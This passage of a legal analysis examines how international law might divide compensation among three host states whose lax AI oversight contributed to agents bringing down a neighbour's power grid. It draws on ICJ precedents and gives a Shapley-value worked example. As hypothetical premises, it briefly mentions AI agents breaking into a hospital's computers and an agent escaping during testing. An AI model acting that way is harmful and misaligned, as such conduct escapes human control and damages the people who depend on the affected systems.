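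To win its claim against A, D must prove that A's failure caused the damage despite two independent decisions: the developer in B chose to cut its tests, and B's government chose not to stop it. Even under overwhelming pressure from A, the developer could not have broken an enforced rule without being caught. D would probably lose this claim unless the documents provided extraordinarily strong evidence.

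The causal link between C and the damage is even weaker. C never had any rules, so nothing it did explains why the developer in B changed its behaviour. D therefore has no realistic claim against C for this loss.

### Tracing the loss in version 2

In version 2, D's investigators must reconstruct how agents from many firms affected one another. If one large firm kept no logs, they may not be able to tell whether its agents started the chain or reacted to it. This makes the first link much weaker than in version 1. D can perhaps show that the agents' combined activity caused the loss without explaining every exchange, just as climate scientists do not trace individual molecules.

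The third link has a different weakness. Suppose D's electricity grid fails when the load from foreign agents exceeds 95 units. A, B and C's agents add 40 units per state, so the load reaches 120 and the grid fails. Diligent supervision would have reduced each state's contribution to 30.

| States that act diligently | Total load | Does the grid fail? |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 120 | Yes |
| One | 110 | Yes |
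| Two | 100 | Yes |
| All three | 90 | No |

No government's diligence alone would have saved the grid. If the court asked about each state separately and applied paragraph 462 strictly, none would owe compensation, although the loss would not have occurred if all three had done their duty. The 2007 judgment makes this result look especially odd, because the court took account of what states could achieve together when it described the duty but not when it considered compensation.

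D's best answer comes from the climate opinion. In paragraph 433 the court referred to the wrongful act of a state "or group of States", and in paragraph 437 it asked how far damage can be attributed to "a particular State or group of States". D can argue that the judge should first ask whether diligence by the whole group would have prevented the loss, and only then decide what each member owes. D can add that in 2022 the court refused to exempt a state from all reparation merely because the damage had concurrent causes.

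The three governments would respond that they never acted as a group, and that two brief references are a weak basis for such an important rule. They have a point, because the court did not explain how group causation would work when each state commits its own separate breach. But if a judge rejects D's reading, D could prove three breaches and still receive no compensation for its grid.

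## Dividing compensation among the responsible states

If a judge accepts that three careless governments together caused D's grid to fail, each government will dispute its share of the compensation. The climate opinions give no formula for calculating these shares. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did not address compensation. The International Court of Justice explained in paragraphs 449 to 454 what a responsible state owes, but not how several responsible states should divide it.

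Under those paragraphs, a state must undo the consequences of its breach as far as possible. It must first make restitution, which might mean rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems after climate damage, or replacing burnt-out transformers in D's case. If restitution is impossible, the state must pay for any loss that can be valued in money. The total that D may claim is therefore fairly clear in principle. The court noted in paragraph 452 that nobody had asked it to calculate what particular states owed, alone or together. A commentary on Verfassungsblog asks whether a finding of responsibility can do much for climate justice without clearer guidance on reparation.

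### The words missing from paragraph 430

The court came closest to a rule on division in paragraph 430, where it quoted its 2022 judgment on the Congo's claim against Uganda. According to the quotation, where causes attributable to several actors have resulted in injury, responsibility for part of the injury should be allocated among them. Read alone, the quotation implies that each state pays only for its own part.

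But the quotation has an ellipsis in the middle that changes its meaning. In paragraph 98 of the 2022 judgment, the ICJ first said that in some situations of this kind "a single actor may be required to make full reparation", and then that in others responsibility should instead be divided. The shortened version joins the start of the first rule to the end of the second, which removes the option of requiring one state to make full reparation. The case note *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* reads the judgment as allowing both, depending on the circumstances.

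If D lost $100 billion and could sue only B, it might recover the full amount under the first rule but perhaps only a third under the second.

On Verfassungsblog, Reetz reports Paddeu and Jackson's observation that the court's choice of quotation implies some division of compensation among the responsible states. That is a fair inference, since the court probably quoted only half the sentence deliberately. But in paragraph 430 the court was answering a different argument, that the law was unworkable with so many wrongdoers. It did not say that it was abandoning the other rule, which it had stated only three years before, and in paragraph 432 it left apportionment to be decided case by case. D can still ask one state for the whole sum, though that state will quote paragraph 430 in reply.

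The court has never explained when one state must pay in full and when compensation is divided among the responsible states, but its decisions in two earlier cases give some idea.

### Full payment in *Corfu Channel*

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through the strait between Corfu and Albania. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and the *Volage* hit another while towing her. Forty-four sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 mines in the same channel.

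Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and called a witness who said he had seen mines loaded onto the ships. The International Court of Justice (1949) held that this evidence was not conclusive proof and that the minelayers remained unknown. The Court's summary describes the origin of the mines as "a matter for conjecture".

The court could still infer that Albania knew about the mines. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired on foreign ships, and its lookouts could hardly have missed the minelaying so near the coast. According to the extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), Albania therefore had to announce the minefield to shipping in general and warn the British squadron, but it did neither.

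In December 1949, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay £843,947 for the total loss of the *Saumarez*, the damage to the *Volage*, and the deaths and injuries of sailors. This was the full amount Britain had claimed, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 March 1950 vol 472 cc749-50*, 1950). The court deducted nothing for the share of whoever had laid the mines, although the minelayers were surely more to blame than Albania, which had kept quiet about them.

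The International Law Commission drew a general rule from this in its commentary on Article 31 of the responsibility articles. A state must pay for the whole injury even if someone else's conduct also contributed, unless part of the injury can be separated from what the state caused. This rule would strongly favor D in version 2 of the invented case, where no expert can separate the loss into parts.

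*Corfu Channel* is a weaker precedent on division than it looks, however. The court had not identified a second wrongdoer who could share the compensation with Albania. Albania also did not attend the hearings on the amount, so nobody argued for a deduction. Even after the judgment, Albania refused to pay for decades. In the 1990s, Albania and the United Kingdom settled for $2 million, which was less than the 1949 award even before adjusting for inflation.

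### The global sum in *Armed Activities*

The court used both approaches in its 2022 judgment. In occupied Ituri, where Uganda had to disprove causation, it did not reduce the compensation Uganda owed to account for the militias that had burned the villages.

The city of Kisangani was different because Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other there. The Congo claimed compensation from Uganda for all the damage, arguing that the two armies' acts had combined to cause it. Uganda replied that the two states had committed separate wrongs and that each should pay only for its own. The court largely agreed with Uganda, holding that each state was responsible for the damage its own forces caused when acting independently.

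The court then found that it could not apply this rule. The evidence made the Congo's figure of 1,937 injured civilians plausible and showed that shelling had destroyed over 400 homes, but it did not show which army had done what. The court said separately for the injured, the displaced and property that it could not assign Uganda a specific share. Instead, it took Kisangani into account when it fixed one "global sum" for all harm to people and another for all damage to property.

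Under paragraph 106 of the judgment, the court may award a global sum in exceptional cases, when the evidence leaves no doubt that a wrongful act caused a real injury but does not show its exact extent. The court picks a figure within the range the evidence indicates, taking fairness into account. It awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, or $325 million in all. The Congo had asked for about $240 million for property and more than $1 billion for natural resources.

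The judges did not explain how they reached these amounts. Nobody can work out from the judgment how much of Uganda's payment was for the damage in Kisangani, or how much Rwanda would owe if the Congo found a court that could hear its claim.

In paragraph 454 of the climate opinion, the court said that a global sum may be available for climate damage too. D could ask for one if, for example, the failure of its grid had destroyed the hospital records it needed to count its losses. D would still have to prove that a government's neglect caused the loss. A global sum could also complicate a later case. If a court ordered B to pay $40 billion of a $100 billion loss without explaining the figure, a judge who later heard D's claim against A could not tell whether A and C owe the other $60 billion or whether the first court thought that D had proved only $40 billion of damage.

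These cases suggest a pattern, though the court has not stated it as a rule. The court made one state pay for all the damage when that state had failed to guard against other people's acts in a place it controlled, as in Albania's waters and in Ituri. It preferred to divide the compensation when two states had done the same kind of damage side by side.

If the pattern holds, B in version 1 is in Albania's position, and the developer's guilt should not reduce what B owes. Version 2 looks more like Kisangani because three governments failed in parallel, but one difference helps D. Each shell in Kisangani came from one army or the other, even if nobody recorded which. D's grid failed because of the combined load, so even better evidence could not show which government caused which part of the damage.

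### Ways of dividing a loss

The simplest method is to give each state an equal share. A, B and C would each pay about $33.3 billion of a $100 billion loss. A judge would need evidence only of the three breaches, but C, with its small industry and few resources, would pay as much as A.

States have accepted equal shares as a last resort. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, if two states' space objects collide and cause damage in a third state, the two divide the compensation according to fault. They split it equally only if nobody can establish how much each was at fault.

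Climate claimants usually prefer shares based on contribution. In *Lliuya v. RWE*, the farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya, whose house stands below a glacial lake in Peru, asked the German company to pay 0.47% of the cost of making the lake safe, about €17,000. He chose that share because researchers had estimated that RWE was responsible for 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in 2025 because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. But it accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection in proportion to its emissions.

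The arithmetic in *Lliuya* was easy because the claimant relied on a German property law rule that does not require fault, so all of RWE's emissions counted, including those its permits allowed. But a state owes reparation only for a breach, so State A's share should depend on how much danger its neglect added, which may have little to do with the size of its AI industry.

A judge could also divide the loss by fault. A deliberately repealed a rule that worked, which seems worse than C's failure to write one. The ICJ repeated in 2022 that reparation compensates and does not punish, but a host state would have a weak argument that shares based on blame are punishment, because D receives the same total however the three states divide it. The main difficulty is putting numbers on blame. Most people would agree that A behaved worse than C, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that A behaved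 four times worse. A state's blame may also be out of proportion to the damage, as when a minister is reckless about a tiny developer that could never have hurt anyone much.

C would prefer shares based on capability, but this would count its poverty twice, because its lack of resources has already lowered the standard of diligence it had to meet. In the Congo's case against Uganda, Uganda argued that international law does not let a court order a state to pay more than it can afford, while the Congo argued that only the injury mattered. The court did not have to decide between them, because it was satisfied that Uganda could pay $325 million in five yearly instalments. Poverty might therefore limit or delay C's payment, but the court has not used it to divide a loss. If C pays less, either A and B must pay more or D's people must bear the difference.

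The last method is full liability with later recovery. D collects the full compensation from one state, which then recovers the other states' shares from them. Many national legal systems treat joint wrongdoers this way. The Space Liability Convention does too, letting the victim claim the entire amount from either of the two states whose objects collided. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility*, an academic proposal by Nollkaemper and his colleagues, take a similar approach to indivisible injuries.

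This method is the best for D, which would not have to prove any state's share or worry about a government that refuses to appear. After D has been paid, B and A must still divide the loss by settling how much B can recover from A.

Full liability could be disastrous for B, which might pay $100 billion and find no court in which to sue A, because few host states have accepted the jurisdiction of an international court. A government that accepts jurisdiction would in effect insure those that do not. The United Kingdom, for example, could have to pay for the negligence of larger host states, which would give it a strong reason to withdraw its acceptance before a case arose. A judge might also hesitate to charge C the whole amount for a minor failing. For these reasons, a court would probably find full liability easier to impose in version 1, where there is one obvious defendant, than in version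 2.

### What could replace tonnes of carbon

Carbon emissions can be totalled in tonnes and each state's share calculated as a percentage. If a judge wanted to divide an AI loss by contribution, the obvious measures to consider would be training compute, model capability and deployment.

Training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, is the easiest of the three to count. But it measures the size of a training run, not how much care anyone took with the model. A well-tested model may have used ten times as much compute as the carelessly developed one that broke into a hospital's computers. Developers also rent computers abroad, so a firm in C might do all its training in A, and the two governments would disagree about which state the compute should count toward.

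Capability is more closely tied to the danger, because a model that cannot break into a network is unlikely to cause this kind of harm. But test scores cannot be added into a total of which A's models could represent 60%. If one model solves half of a set of hacking problems and another solves the same half, together they still solve half. Dividing compensation by test scores would also give a government a perverse incentive to prefer tests on which its own developers did badly.

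Deployment could mean the number of agents in use or the hours they run. Hours can be added together, and in version 2 the agents' activity overloaded the grid, so deployment might be the best of the three measures for that case. But an hour of a well-supervised agent would count the same as an hour of a reckless one. The count would also miss an agent that escaped during testing. And once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody knows how many copies are running.

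All three measure the amount of activity rather than the breach. Judge Nolte raised a similar objection to using emissions figures to divide climate damage, and the 2022 judgment suggests that the court would take the objection seriously. For some of the damage outside Ituri, the Congo sought 45% of the compensation from Uganda, which was meant to match the proportion of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The court said that this had "no basis in law or in fact". A state's share of the world's training compute is better documented than Uganda's influence was, but it is not obviously more relevant to who caused a blackout.

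### A worked example

A more direct approach is to estimate how much each government's failure increased the chance of the accident. The probabilities below are invented and give the chance, over one year, of an accident that would cost D $100 billion.

| States that fail to act diligently | Chance of the accident |
|---|---:|
| None | 1% |
| Only A | 3% |
| Only B | 2% |
| Only C | 1% |
| A and B | 8% |
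| A and C | 4% |
| B and C | 3% |
| All three | 10% |

The chance of harm is nine percentage points higher when all three states fail to be diligent than when all three are diligent, and those nine points have to be divided among them.

One method is to count how much each state's failure would have added by itself. A's would have added two points, B's one and C's none, for a total of three. The other six points come from the way the failures combine, and this method assigns them to no state. A's and B's failures are much more dangerous together than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because A's untested agents exploit weaknesses that B's inspectors would have found.

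Alternatively, we can start with all three failures and remove one at a time. Removing A's failure lowers the chance from 10% to 3%, or by seven points. Removing B's lowers it to 4%, or by six points, and removing C's lowers it to 8%, or by two. These reductions add up to 15 points, but there are only nine to divide. If each state paid on this basis, A would owe $77.8 billion, B $66.7 billion and C $22.2 billion, and D would collect $166.7 billion for a loss of $100 billion.

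How much one state's failure adds to the harm depends on which other failures are already present. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to handle this problem when players in a game have to divide what they earn together. In his method, the participants join one at a time, and each one's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every possible order. With three states there are six orders.

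| Order in which the states fail | Points A adds | Points B adds | Points C adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

In the first row, for example, A fails first and raises the chance from 1% to 3%. B then raises it to 8%, and C to 10%. The increases in each row add up to nine percentage points, so the averages do too. A is responsible for half of the added danger, B for 38.9% and C for 11.1%.

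The order is imaginary, so the method does not depend on whether A really repealed its rule before B stopped its inspections. This is an advantage when the breaches overlap for years. A also gets no credit for showing that B was careless first.

Now suppose that A's developers used 60% of the relevant training compute, B's 30% and C's 10%. The amounts, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Method | A pays | B pays | C pays | D bears |
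|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Shares of training compute | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 38.9 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, less the 1% baseline | 45 | 35 | 10 | 10 |

B would much prefer to divide compensation by compute, which would save it $8.9 billion compared with the Shapley value. Its developers are only half the size of A's, but its failure to inspect them is nearly as dangerous as A's failure because of the two failures' combined effect, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

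The last row covers accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented. Even if all three governments had done their duty, D would have faced a 1% chance of the same loss, a tenth of the 10% chance it actually faced. If the judge deducts that tenth, D recovers $90 billion and bears the remaining $10 billion.

Whether to make the deduction is a legal question. If the 1% of cases in which an accident happens despite diligence are a subset of those in which one happens without it, there is a 90% chance that the breaches caused this accident. A judge who treats causation as all or nothing, and finds 90% sufficiently certain, would award the full $100 billion. Another judge might reduce the award to reflect the doubt. The commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia did something similar. The ICJ noted in 2022 that such commissions have accepted less rigorous proof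 for mass claims and reduced the awards to account for the uncertainty.

The deduction grows quickly when fewer states are at fault. If A had been diligent and only B and C had failed, the chance would have been 3%, and the baseline would account for a third of that chance. D would bear $33.3 billion of the loss, and B's lawyers would argue that a two-thirds probability is a weak basis for calling B's neglect the cause.

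D's own conduct could also reduce the award. Under Article 39 of the responsibility articles, a court takes into account any negligence by the injured state that contributed to its injury. If D's grid operator had ignored warnings to limit the load that foreign agents could place on the grid, A, B and C would all ask for a reduction before disputing their individual shares.

### The grid that no single state could save

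The Shapley value also gives a sensible result in the version of the grid case where diligence by one or even two of the governments would have made no difference. In that version, D's grid could carry 95 units. The load would have been 90 if all three states had been diligent, and each careless state added 10.

Removing one state's failure at a time gives every state a share of zero, because the other two failures would still bring down the grid. Averaging the harm each state adds over all the possible orders of failure gives each state a third. In every order, the first failure raises the load from 90 to 100 and brings down the grid, and the later failures add no harm. Each state comes first in two of the six orders.

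This method removes one practical objection to D's argument, that a judge who accepted it would have no principled way to divide the compensation. But the method assumes that the three governments' breaches caused the loss. To establish that they owe anything, D must first persuade the judge to treat them as a group when deciding causation.

### Objections to the calculation

No international court has used the Shapley value to divide compensation among states. Economists have used it to share the cost of joint projects, usually working from bills and budgets. Here the inputs are probabilities, and seven of the eight are for situations that never occurred. The number of estimates doubles with each additional state, so a claim against ten host states would need 1,024.

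A single figure can change the result greatly. Suppose A and B persuade the judge that their two failures together would have produced a 5% chance of an accident instead of 8%, and nothing else in the table changes. A's share falls to $44.4 billion and B's to $33.3 billion, while C's doubles to $22.2 billion. C's share rises because its failure now appears to add much more to the other two, even though the disputed figure concerned only A and B. C, the state least able to afford experts, would have to hire them to argue about the dangers of other countries' software.

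The court's treatment of expert evidence in 2022 is not encouraging either. An expert it had appointed applied percentage discounts to the Congo's property claims because the evidence was poor, but the court refused to rely on the discounts because he had not explained them. It also rejected an economic model of the war's effect on national income. It said such models may be good enough for science or policy advice, but it was not convinced that this one was reliable enough for an award of reparation. A table of accident probabilities would be open to the same criticism unless much of it came from tests.

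If the developers kept the models involved, experts could run copies of the agents together in a simulated grid, with and without the safeguards that each government should have required, and count the failures. They would need thousands of runs to distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 4% one, but computers can do that. B would rightly object that a simulation leaves out how real operators would have reacted. Still, the fighting in Kisangani can't be rerun at all, so a simulation would provide evidence that nobody could produce in that case.

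A judge who distrusts the exact figures might still find the method useful when setting a global sum. Because "equitable considerations" is a broad phrase, a range such as 35% to 45% for B would at least show that an award of $40 billion had some basis. It would also help a later court work out what A still owed, which the 2022 judgment did not do for Rwanda.

D should probably begin by claiming the whole loss from whichever state it can sue, relying on *Corfu Channel* and the full text of paragraph 98, and leave that state to argue for a division and supply the numbers. D should offer its own calculation only if the judge decides to divide the loss.

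Host states could avoid much of the dispute by agreeing on a method before an accident happens. Parties to the Space Liability Convention did this in 1972, when few space objects had caused damage and no government knew which side of a claim it would be on. Governments are in roughly the same position on AI accidents now, but one whose developers have just brought down a neighbour's power grid will favour a formula that reduces its own share of the compensation.
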